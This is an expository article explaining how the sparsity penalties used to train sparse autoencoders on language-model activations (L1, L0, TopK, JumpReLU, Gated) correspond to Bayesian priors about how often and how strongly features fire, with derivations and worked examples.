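# What Prior Beliefs About Neural Representations Do Sparsity Penalties Encode?

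## What is a sparsity penalty, and in what sense does it state a belief?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts people can interpret. Training balances the error in rebuilding the original activity from these parts against a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number or size of the parts in use. In Bayesian statistics, a penalty of this kind corresponds to a prior, which is a probability distribution that someone assigns to the parts before seeing any data.

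The correspondence matters because people train SAEs mostly to find out what the parts are, and the data alone do not determine this. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, concede that SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting and steering concepts that researchers had named in advance. They defend SAEs as tools for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to name, a use in which the penalty partly determines which concepts are found.

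### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this vector has 512 entries. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained some of the early SAEs for language on this model in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

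Single entries seldom have a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron of a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, that is, in fixed patterns across all the entries at once. A feature is something the model itself represents, such as the fact that a passage is in French, and the usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction. On this linear picture, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, an activation vector x is a weighted sum of directions d, with weights z that give the strength of each feature:

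x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In superposition, the number of features, m, exceeds the number of entries, n. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks that had to pass five features through two numbers. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions.

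Rare features can overlap with little harm because overlapping features interfere only when they are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which two on-or-off features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. This number is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then zero, as it is when neither is on. If each feature is on independently for one token in a hundred, both are on for one token in ten thousand.

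### Why the data leave the decomposition open

Superposition saves space in the model but makes the features harder to recover from its activations. Shi and colleagues place three directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three weights doesn't change the resulting vector. For example, the weights (1, 0, 0) reconstruct an activation vector equal to d₁ exactly, but so do (2, 1, 1) and (7, 6, 6).

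The same ambiguity arises at scale. With m weights and n entries, the weights that fit a given activation vector perfectly form a space of at least m − n dimensions, if any fit exists. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 parts, which leaves 130,560 dimensions of freedom, though requiring non-negative weights rules out some of these solutions. More data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, because each new activation vector has its own unknown weights. In a real model, the directions are also unknown.

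Choosing among the fits requires some preference, usually for sparsity. Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of non-zero weights, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. The weights (1, 0, 0) have an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1, while (2, 1, 1) have an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 4. The first set is sparser by both measures, but in other cases the two can disagree.

### The autoencoder and its loss

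An SAE puts this preference into a form that scales to billions of activation vectors. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a matrix of trained weights, b and c are trained offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The entries of z are the latents. Each latent is meant to track one feature, though nothing guarantees that it does. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as

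x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the atoms, the learned directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts everything to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, R is the sparsity penalty, and λ is a number that the researcher sets to fix the exchange rate between them. Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both used L1 for R. Other designs cap the number of active latents outright and need no penalty term.

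Cunningham and colleagues held every atom at a fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve all the latents and double all the atoms, which would lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. The fixed length also sets the scale for measuring how strong a latent is. This matters for any Bayesian reading of the penalty, because a prior about latent strength would have no definite content without a scale.

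### From penalty to prior

Bayesian inference needs two ingredients here. The prior p(z) is the distribution of latent values before the data come in. The likelihood p(x | z) is the probability of observing the activation vector x if the latent values were z. Bayes' rule multiplies them to give the posterior, the distribution of latent values once x is known:

p(z | x) ∝ p(x | z) p(z)

The MAP estimate (for "maximum a posteriori") is the z at which the posterior peaks.

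To get a likelihood at all, the model of the data must include noise, as Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out. Suppose that x = Dz + ε, leaving out the offset b for brevity, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every entry. The language model need not be random for this to make sense. In the version that Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, give, ε is simply the variation that the directions leave unexplained. The Gaussian formula then makes small errors likely and large ones unlikely:

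p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²)

Put this into Bayes' rule and take the negative logarithm of both sides. Products turn into sums, and the peak of the posterior turns into the minimum of

‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² − log p(z) + constant

Multiplying by 2σ² does not move the minimum:

‖x − Dz‖² − 2σ² log p(z) + constant

This is the SAE's loss for one token, term by term, provided that

λR(z) = −2σ² log p(z) + constant

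or, solved for the prior, p(z) ∝ exp(−λR(z) / 2σ²). Every step runs backwards as well. Given squared error and a penalty R, there is one prior that makes minimising the loss the same as finding the MAP estimate, so long as exp(−λR(z) / 2σ²) has a finite total and can serve as a probability distribution.

In the example of the three directions in the plane, the weights (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) reconstruct the activation vector equally well, so their likelihoods are equal and only the prior distinguishes them. With an L1 penalty and λ/2σ² equal to 1, their prior densities are proportional to exp(−1) and exp(−4), so the sparse solution is about twenty times as probable as the other.

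The derivation takes the dictionary as given and applies to the latent values that exactly minimise the loss. Sparse coding, the older method, searches for those values separately for each activation vector. An SAE's encoder approximates them in a single pass, and Mencattini and colleagues define the resulting excess loss as the amortization gap. The derivation does not settle the dispute over whether minimising the loss commits a researcher to the matching prior.

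### What λ measures

It is tempting to treat λ as the strength of the belief in sparsity. The formula does not allow it. Write the prior as p(z) ∝ exp(−βR(z)), so that β alone measures how steeply probability falls as the penalty rises. Then

λ = 2σ²β

and λ is the product of a belief about noise and a belief about latents. Girrbach and Akata keep the two visibly apart in their loss, with 1/2σ² in front of the squared error and β in front of the L1 term. Mencattini and colleagues start the same way and then absorb σ² into the penalty's weight, after which nobody can recover either number from it.

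Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries with a sparsity weight of 0.00086. With their loss as written, this means σ²β = 0.00043. The noise variance could be 0.00043 with β = 1, which gives a prior mean of 1 for each latent, or a hundred times smaller with β = 100, which gives a prior mean of 0.01. These are very different beliefs about the model, but they give the same MAP estimate on every token. A researcher who raises λ may believe that features are weaker or rarer, or may only expect the dictionary to leave more of the activation vector unexplained. The reconstruction error of a trained SAE gives some idea of σ², but that error depends on the λ used in training.

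### Where the penalty came from

The penalty began in the study of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short, oriented edges. They trained 192 atoms on 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of natural scenery, optimising only for a code that was sparse and preserved the image. Most of the atoms became small oriented edge detectors, much like the cells' response patterns. Principal component analysis, the standard alternative, produces less localised components.

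Their text introduces the penalty as a cost for "sparseness". A figure caption adds the Bayesian reading, that the cost may also be seen as the negative logarithm of a prior if the coefficients are statistically independent. A few months later, in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, Olshausen (1996) credited that observation to Harpur and Prager and worked it out in full, including the formula λ = 2σ²β. He also remarked that the original algorithm had not started from likelihoods.

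Olshausen and Field tried three sparsity costs for a coefficient a: |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²). The second corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The third corresponds to no proper prior, because exp(−βR) levels off at a positive value for large a, so its integral is infinite. All three costs gave qualitatively similar atoms, so the experiment offered little reason to prefer one of these priors to another for natural images. It doesn't show whether the choice matters as little for language models.

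Olshausen's memo also describes the geometry when there are more atoms than dimensions. The likelihood forms a ridge, equally high at every set of coefficients that reconstructs the input perfectly. Multiplying by the prior moves the peak off the crest, towards zero and towards the axes, where few coefficients are active. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied this case at length in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* and observed that, when atoms overlap, sparsifying selects only those needed to represent a given input.

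Researchers brought the method to language models through work on superposition. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the 1997 paper for the problem they were solving, name Yun and colleagues (2021) and Sharkey and colleagues as forerunners. They published their results in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues published theirs, from 8 billion activation vectors, in October. Bricken and colleagues justified sparsity with a prior stated in words. They argued that superposition works only with sparse features, and they appealed to an old hypothesis that many natural variables are sparse. They also chose the SAE over stronger sparse-coding methods, partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the language model itself cannot access. The explicit Bayesian treatment of SAEs came later, in work including *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025).

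### The four beliefs in a prior over latents

Latent activations can be arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per latent. A prior over this table covers how often latents fire, how strongly they fire when they do, whether they fire together, and whether they behave the same way from one token to the next.

The shape of R determines how often a latent is expected to be active and how strongly. Its behaviour near zero affects how likely the latent is to be inactive, and its growth further out affects how likely large values are. log(1 + a²) grows slowly, so large values remain plausible, while |a| grows linearly and makes them much rarer. If the same R applies to every latent, as with a plain L1 or L0 penalty, the prior also gives every latent the same expected firing rate and strength.

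L1 and L0 penalties encode the belief that latents are independent. Both penalties are sums over latents, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior is a product of separate distributions, one for each latent. Under this prior, learning that a latent for Paris is active doesn't change the probability that a latent for France is active. Girrbach and Akata list this kind of independence among the assumptions they need to derive the L1 loss. It holds only before the data are observed. Once x is known, the latents are dependent in the posterior, because they are alternative explanations for x.

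The loss is also a sum over tokens, with the same λ and R for each. Lubana and colleagues prove that the prior therefore treats the latents on different tokens as independent draws from one distribution. Under this prior, the number of active latents has the same distribution at the first word of a document as at the thousandth. Mencattini and colleagues extend the argument to image patches and state it as a symmetry, meaning that reordering the activation vectors and their latents in the same way does not change the loss.

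Replacing L1 with another additive penalty changes only the first two of the four beliefs. Olshausen suggested in 1996 that the prior could use a different β for each coefficient, and that a Markov random field, a model in which variables depend on their neighbours, could represent the dependencies among the coefficients.

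## What does the L1 penalty assume about how strongly features fire?

For the L1 penalty, R(z) is the absolute value |z|, and the formula p(z) ∝ exp(−βR(z)) gives each latent the prior

p(z) = (β/2) exp(−β|z|)

Statisticians call this the Laplace or double-exponential distribution. It has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The ReLU in an SAE's encoder rules out negative latents, so only the right-hand half applies. Doubling its height restores a total probability of 1 and gives the exponential distribution

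p(z) = β exp(−βz) for z ≥ 0

whose mean is 1/β.

The link between the L1 penalty and the Laplace prior comes from regression. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the Lasso, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others while limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values. He observed that the Lasso's weights are the MAP estimate under independent Laplace priors. With the dictionary fixed, finding the latents for one activation vector under an L1 penalty is a Lasso problem in which the atoms are the predictors. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat the encoder of an L1 SAE as a one-pass approximation to the Lasso.

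Ridge regression, an older method, penalises squared weights instead. The survey *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017) explains that this penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. A Gaussian density is flat at its peak, so the pull towards zero weakens as a weight shrinks, and the weight never reaches zero. The Laplace density has a corner at zero, and its pull stays equally strong however small the weight becomes.

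### Soft thresholding

A single atom is enough to show what this pull does. Let d be an atom of length 1, and let a = d·x be the size of the activation vector's component along it. The squared error ‖x − zd‖² then equals (a − z)² plus a constant, which comes from the part of x at right angles to d. The problem is to minimise

(a − z)² + λz over z ≥ 0

The derivative, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, that point is negative and the loss rises everywhere to the right of zero, so the best allowed value is zero itself. Both cases fit in one formula:

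z = max(a − λ/2, 0)

This operation is called soft thresholding. For the squared penalty, the same steps give z = a/(1 + λ). With λ = 2, the two rules compare as follows.

| Input a | Estimate with L1 penalty | Estimate with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 3.33 |

The squared penalty reduces every input by two thirds, while the L1 penalty subtracts 1 from inputs greater than 1 and sets the rest to zero.

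The loss is constant because the logarithm of the exponential prior falls by β for every unit of z, however large z is. The log-likelihood has slope (a − z)/σ², so the estimate settles where this slope equals β, which gives a − z = σ²β = λ/2. If σ = 1, an input of 10 is ten standard deviations from zero and the latent is almost certainly active, yet the estimate drops by as much as it does for an input of 1.5. Removing this loss for strong inputs requires a prior whose logarithm flattens out at large values.

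The encoder of an SAE has the right form for this operation. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) starts a standard iterative algorithm for the L1 problem with every latent at zero and takes a single step. The step measures x along each atom, subtracts a threshold and replaces negative results with zero, which is what a ReLU encoder with a negative offset does. (The threshold is λ rather than λ/2 because the paper halves the squared error.) One step gives the exact answer when the atoms are at right angles, but in superposition they overlap, and the trained encoder can only approximate that answer.

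### Rare but strong

An exponential density is highest at zero and falls from there, so for every β, small values are more likely than large ones. Changing β only changes how fast the density falls, so this one parameter sets both how often a latent is near zero and how strong it gets.

No value of β makes an exponential prior fit a feature that is rare but strong, such as one that has strength 10 on one token in a hundred and is absent from the rest. For the prior to give values of 10 or more a probability of 1%, its mean must be about 2.2, but then the latent would exceed 1 on 63% of tokens. If β is instead large enough that the latent exceeds 1 on only 1% of tokens, the probability that it exceeds 10 is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰.

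The prior is also continuous, so it assigns zero probability to a value of exactly zero. The output contains zeros because the MAP estimate takes the peak of the posterior. With σ = 1 and β = 1, for example, an input of 0.5 gives a MAP estimate of 0, while the posterior mean is about 0.64.

Park and Casella (2008), in *The Bayesian Lasso*, worked with the whole posterior instead of its peak. They built the Laplace prior by drawing a variance from an exponential distribution, then a value from a Gaussian with that variance, which made the posterior easy to sample. On a diabetes dataset with 442 records and ten predictors, the posterior medians were close to the Lasso's estimates but not exactly sparse. Agreement on ten predictors is weak support for the prior in a dictionary of thousands of atoms. At that size, vectors of Laplace draws are not even approximately sparse, and Bhadra and colleagues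 report that the full posterior lacks the guarantees that hold for its mode.

### One λ, one scale

An L1 penalty with a single λ subtracts the same amount from every latent, however strongly it usually fires. With λ = 2, that amount is 1, so a latent that typically receives an input of 20 loses 5% of it, one that typically receives 2 loses half, and one whose inputs never exceed 1 never fires. Using the same prior for every latent is reasonable only if all features have roughly the same scale.

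Regression has the same difficulty, and Tibshirani dealt with it by standardising the predictors before fitting. Park and Casella note that the parameter of a plain Laplace prior has the inverse units of the data, so its value must change when the units do. For an SAE, if we multiply every activation vector by ten, we must also multiply λ by ten to get the same solution in the new units.

The derivation of soft thresholding also requires atoms of a fixed length. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the lengths because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the atoms. Anthropic's interpretability team instead left the lengths free and multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its atom, as described in an April 2024 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The product is the size of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, which stays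 the same when the latent shrinks and the atom grows to match. In this version, the Laplace prior applies to contributions.

Neither remedy gives different features different scales. Chaudhry and colleagues do so by giving each latent its own penalty weight, which amounts to a separate β for each. They also add a small squared penalty for stability. The weight rises as the latent's running average activation falls, up to a cap, so latents with a high average avoid most of the shrinkage. But the average includes tokens on which the latent is zero. A latent that reaches 10 on one token in a thousand and is zero on the rest has the same average as one that sits at 0.01 on every token, so both get the same heavy penalty weight. The scheme relaxes the assumption of a common scale, but it still treats latents that fire rarely as if they fired weakly.

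A shared penalty can also permanently disable latents. ReLU passes back no gradient for a negative input, so a latent that falls below its threshold on every token receives no gradient that could reactivate it. In February 2024, the Transformer Circuits Thread attributed a cluster of almost inactive latents to the L1 penalty suppressing them before they learned a useful direction.

### Measuring shrinkage in trained SAEs

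Soft thresholding implies that L1 SAEs should understate activations by a constant amount. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, tested this on the six layers of Pythia-70M. Their training loss divides the squared error by the number of entries, 512, and has an L1 coefficient of 0.002. For a feature that does not overlap with others, the predicted reduction is about 0.51 per activation.

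They compared the length of each reconstruction with the length of the original activation vector. The ratio averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and was 0.995 in the last. They then froze the encoder so that the same latents fired on the same tokens, added a scaling factor for each latent, and retrained the decoder without the penalty. The ratios in the first five layers rose to between 0.92 and 0.98, and the reconstruction error fell by about 9%.

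The pattern across latents supported only part of the theory. Weakly firing latents needed the largest scaling factors, as a constant loss implies, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of strength. But frequent latents also needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79, even though firing rate drops out of the derivation and so should not have mattered. The single-feature model therefore leaves out something important about real SAEs, and interference between overlapping features is an obvious candidate.

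The ratio of lengths is also an imperfect measure. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a reconstruction with some error but no bias is still shorter than the original on average, since it misses part of the vector. They used a different quantity, γ, defined so that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimises the squared error:

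γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

Here E is the average over tokens. An SAE without shrinkage has γ = 1. A value of 0.9 would mean that all reconstructions should be about 11% longer.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with different values of λ and found that γ was below 1 for L1 SAEs, both on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B. On the one-layer model, γ fell further as λ rose, as the formula for soft thresholding predicts.

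### Separating selection from magnitude

The encoder of an L1 SAE uses one number both to decide whether a latent is active and to estimate how active it is. Some penalty is necessary in the first step to keep the code sparse, but in the second it only introduces bias. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses a separate path for each step. One path computes a score for each latent and switches the latent on if the score is positive. The other estimates the magnitude. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive scores, so it no longer directly biases the magnitudes.

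A switch has no useful gradient, so an extra loss term trains the scores to reconstruct the activation vector through a frozen copy of the decoder. The two paths share their directions and differ only in scale and offset. The encoder therefore reduces to a linear map followed by a function that sets values below a threshold to zero and passes values above it through at full size.

Gated SAEs had γ close to 1. The reconstruction comparison covered the one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and gave the L1 SAEs 50% larger dictionaries to equalise training compute. At many sites the Gated SAEs still needed only half as many active latents for the same fidelity. In a blinded study with 342 ratings, people found the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable. Anthropic's team confirmed a significant gain over L1 SAEs in a June 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

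Correcting the magnitudes explains only a small part of this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated SAE, so they concluded that the Gated SAE had also learned better directions. The L1 prior had thus affected which directions the SAE found, and rescaling the latents could not correct them.

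Two experiments kept the same latents active and refitted only their strengths. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compared L1 SAEs with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents and need no L1 penalty. Refitting raised the strengths in the L1 SAEs on average but not in the TopK SAEs, and it closed only part of the gap between them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model with known features. Refitting raised the strengths by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and changed them by 0.05% in the TopK SAE, and it closed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap. The toy result is cleaner evidence that L1 shrinks latents, but it overstates how much refitting helps in a language model.

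Shrinkage is still a common reason for avoiding L1. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses SAEs to study reasoning in language models, cites it as the reason for choosing TopK.

### Shrinkage without an L1 penalty

Even without the penalty, a latent's activation may not match the true strength of its feature. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed SAEs trained on reconstruction error alone and found that features could still shrink or vanish because of superposition.

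In one of their examples, two features point in opposite directions and have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The activation vector contains only the difference, 0.2, and the SAE returns 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The reconstruction is perfect, so γ would show no shrinkage. A better penalty could not recover the original strengths either, because a single feature at 0.2 would produce the same activation vector. Cui and colleagues prove that such errors disappear when features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. Their result concerns the independence of features more than the L1 prior, but it limits what γ can establish, because the latents may be far from the features even when γ is 1 and the reconstructions have the right scale.

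### The case for L1

L1 became the default because it makes optimization easier. For a fixed dictionary, squared error plus an L1 penalty is convex in the latents, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Tibshirani considered penalties of the form Σ|z|^q, which approach a count of the non-zero values as q goes to zero, and noted that q = 1 is the smallest exponent that keeps the problem convex. SAE training loses part of this advantage because it also learns the encoder and dictionary, and the joint problem is not convex. L1 still supplies a gradient for every active latent, whereas a count of active latents has zero gradient except where it jumps.

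Tibshirani's simulations suggest how much a wrong prior can increase error. He compared the Lasso with ridge regression and with subset selection, which keeps a limited number of predictors and does not shrink their weights. When one of eight true weights was 5 and the others were zero, the median error was 0.64 for subset selection, 0.89 for the Lasso and 3.53 for ridge regression. When all eight were 0.85, the order reversed, with 2.30 for ridge regression, 5.30 for the Lasso and 9.05 for subset selection. The Lasso was close to the best method when weights were few and large, and it avoided the worst result when they were many and small, so it is a sensible default when it is unclear which case applies. If features are rare and strong, the first simulation is the closer analogy.

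L1 also discourages wasteful combinations of latents. Suppose an activation vector of length 1 lies exactly along one atom, and two other atoms lie 60 degrees to either side of it. The single atom reconstructs the vector with a strength of 1. The other two can also reconstruct it, each with a strength of 1, because their sideways parts cancel. If a TopK SAE allows two or more active latents, its loss is the same for both solutions, but the L1 penalty is twice as high for the pair. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces an ambiguity in TopK SAEs to this tie, along the direction in which activation vectors vary most. Adding an L1 term to the TopK loss favoured the single aligned latent and made important latents more reproducible across training runs.

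## What do L0, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU assume about how many features fire?

A spike-and-slab prior has separate parameters for how often a latent fires and how strongly, whereas the exponential prior behind the L1 penalty uses one parameter for both. A latent is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike), and with probability π its value comes from a spread-out distribution (the slab). If a feature fires on one token in a hundred with a strength of about 10, π is 0.01 and the slab covers values around 10.

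Statisticians developed the spike-and-slab prior for choosing which predictors to include in a regression. *Spike and Slab Variable Selection* (Ishwaran and Rao, 2005) traces it to Lempers in 1971 and to Mitchell and Beauchamp in 1988. The name comes from Mitchell and Beauchamp's version, which combined a point mass at zero with a uniform slab. In 1993 George and McCulloch replaced both parts with Gaussians centred on zero, one narrow and one wide, so that an unimportant coefficient is small rather than exactly zero.

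Four years later, *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection* (George and McCulloch, 1997) compared the two kinds of spike. With two Gaussians, a researcher can choose the widths so that the curves cross at the smallest effect that matters in practice. With a point mass, any non-zero effect, however small, enters the model once there is enough data. This matters less for an SAE, which has only one activation vector from which to estimate each token's latent values. The point mass suits SAEs better because their latents are exactly zero on most tokens.

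### The price of an active latent

The recipe p(z) ∝ exp(−λR(z)/2σ²) doesn't give a valid probability distribution for an L0 penalty. The penalty is the same for every non-zero value, so the density is constant away from zero and integrates to infinity. The density is higher at zero, but a single point has no width, so this adds no probability. A spike-and-slab prior fixes both problems by giving exactly zero its own probability (the spike) and drawing non-zero values from a distribution with finite spread (the slab).

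Polson and Sun (2017), in *Bayesian l0 Regularized Least Squares*, connect this prior to the L0 penalty by splitting each coefficient into an on/off indicator and a strength. For a latent, write z = sv. The indicator s is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, and the strength v has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ². (As with the Laplace prior, only the positive half applies to an SAE, which leaves the derivation unchanged.) The joint prior is

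p(s, v) ∝ πˢ(1 − π)¹⁻ˢ exp(−v²/2τ²)

An active latent contributes −log π to the negative logarithm and an inactive one contributes −log(1 − π). The difference is log((1 − π)/π), so

−log p(s, v) = s log((1 − π)/π) + v²/2τ² + constant

Summing over latents, adding the squared-error term from the likelihood and multiplying by 2σ² gives the quantity that the joint mode minimises:

‖x − Dz‖² + (σ²/τ²) Σv² + 2σ² log((1 − π)/π) × L0

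The last term is an L0 penalty with

λ = 2σ² log((1 − π)/π)

Each active latent adds this amount to the loss, however strongly it fires. The amount is positive if π is below one half, and it rises as π falls. The middle term is the squared penalty of ridge regression, and it vanishes when the slab is much wider than the noise.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, with up to 64 latents active per token. An average of 64 corresponds to π = 1/256. The natural logarithm of 255 is about 5.54, so with σ = 1 the penalty per active latent is about 11.1.

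The single-atom problem from the discussion of L1 shows what this price does. If the input along the atom is a, leaving the latent at zero costs a² in squared error. Setting it to a removes that error and costs λ. With a wide slab, the best choice is therefore

z = a if a > √λ, and 0 otherwise

Statisticians call this hard thresholding. The threshold here is √11.1, or about 3.3, and the L0 penalty leaves inputs above it unchanged. An L1 penalty with the same threshold would shrink inputs of 4 and 10 to 0.7 and 6.7. With a slab of τ = 10, the ridge term would shrink inputs above the L0 threshold by only 1%.

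The penalty per active latent depends only weakly on how rarely latents fire, because π enters through a logarithm. In a dictionary eight times as large with 64 latents still active, π falls to 1/2,048, but the penalty rises only to 15.2 and the threshold to 3.9. Enlarging the dictionary without changing λ or σ keeps π the same, so the expected number of active latents per token under the prior grows in proportion to the dictionary's size.

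Hard thresholding never returns a value between 0 and 3.3, although the prior allows such values. This gap comes from taking the mode, as do the exact zeros of L1. With τ = 10, about a quarter of active latents have strengths below the threshold, and the joint mode sets most of these to zero.

### What the mode leaves out

The penalty for each active latent does not depend on the slab's width τ. The joint density includes a strength for every latent, even an inactive one, so the slab's normalising constant is the same whether the latent is on or off, and it cancels. The penalty is 11.1 whether τ is 10 or 1,000.

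The width does affect the probability that the latent is on, which requires averaging over all possible strengths. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018), in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, derive this probability for predictors at right angles. With σ = 1 and an atom of length 1, their result becomes

P(on | a) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) √(1 + τ²) exp(−a²τ²/2(1 + τ²)))

The exponential shrinks as the input grows, which raises the probability. The square root lowers the probability when the slab is wide, because a wide slab spreads its probability over a large range and leaves little for the value that occurred. For π = 1/256 and an input of 4, the results are as follows.

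| Slab width τ | Joint-mode estimate | Probability that the latent is on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.96 | 52% |
| 100 | 4.00 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 1% |

Restricting the slab to positive values roughly doubles the odds in the last column, but the probability still falls to zero as τ grows. Polson and Sun note that people usually want a very wide slab to avoid shrinking real signals. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2001), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, warn that an overly diffuse slab leaves too little probability on the models that use it. The L0 penalty avoids shrinkage by assuming a very wide slab, but under that prior a latent just above the threshold is probably off.

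Slab width also changes the penalty per active latent if the aim is to find the most probable set of active latents rather than the most probable set and strengths together. *Sparsity Pattern Recovery in Bernoulli-Gaussian Signal Model* (2010) gives the total penalty for a set after averaging over strengths, and it includes a term that grows with the slab's variance. When atoms do not overlap, this term adds σ² log(1 + τ²/σ²) for each active latent. With σ = 1 and τ = 10, this adds 4.6, raising the penalty per latent from 11.1 to 15.7. Applying the joint-mode formula to a penalty of 15.7 would give a firing rate of about one token in 2,560, which is ten times too low. An L0 penalty therefore implies a definite firing rate only given the noise level, the slab width and a choice between maximising and averaging over strengths.

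Overlap between atoms makes selection less reliable. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner simulated regressions with 40 observations and nine predictors, three of which had no effect. When the predictors were unrelated, a prior with a point-mass spike and independent Gaussian strengths gave each predictor with no effect a probability above one half of having one in 11 to 13 of 100 datasets. When neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.8, this happened in 44 to 58. These rates do not carry over to an SAE, because six of the nine predictors had real effects and the method had to learn π, but they show that a spike-and-slab prior can produce many false positives when predictors overlap, as atoms must in superposition.

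### JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained SAEs with the L0 penalty itself. Their encoder computes the usual linear map, u = W(x − b) + c, and then applies the JumpReLU function to each entry:

z = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent has its own threshold θ, which training adjusts along with the other parameters. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents.

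Like the switch in a Gated SAE, the threshold gets no useful gradient from a single token. But the average loss over all tokens changes smoothly with θ, because raising θ slightly switches off only the inputs just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the gradient of this average and estimated it from inputs in a narrow window around θ. Switching off one of these inputs lowers the penalty by λ but usually increases the squared error, and the threshold settles where the two effects balance on average. For an atom that overlaps with no others, switching off an input of size θ adds θ² to the error, so the effects balance at θ = √λ, the same hard threshold that follows from the spike-and-slab prior.

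Every latent has the same λ and hence the same π, so separate thresholds don't encode a separate belief about each latent. The thresholds can differ because atoms overlap to different degrees, so the error from switching off a latent depends on how much the other active latents already explain. The trained latents also don't all fire equally often. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06% fired on more than 10% of tokens. If 100 latents were active per token and all latents fired equally often, each would fire on less than 0.1% of tokens.

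The values of λ used in practice are also hard to interpret as beliefs about how rarely latents fire. Bussmann and colleagues used penalties of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02 to get roughly 64, 32 and 16 active latents in JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Going from 64 to 16 changes π from 1/256 to 1/1,024, which raises log((1 − π)/π) by only a quarter. The penalty rose twentyfold, so σ² would have to rise about sixteenfold to account for the rest. With σ² fixed, the higher penalty would imply that a latent fires on one token in 10⁴⁸. In effect, λ sets a threshold and the data determine how many latents exceed it, so the resulting firing rate need not equal the π of the matching prior.

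### TopK

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher has no λ to tune. The loss in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* is the squared error plus a small auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

Lubana and colleagues derive the matching prior by treating the constraint as a penalty on (L0 − k)² and making its weight so large that exactly k latents must fire. All sets of k latents are then equally likely. The strengths of the active latents are independent and uniform between zero and an arbitrary upper limit, much like Mitchell and Beauchamp's slab, so the prior doesn't specify how strong an active latent typically is.

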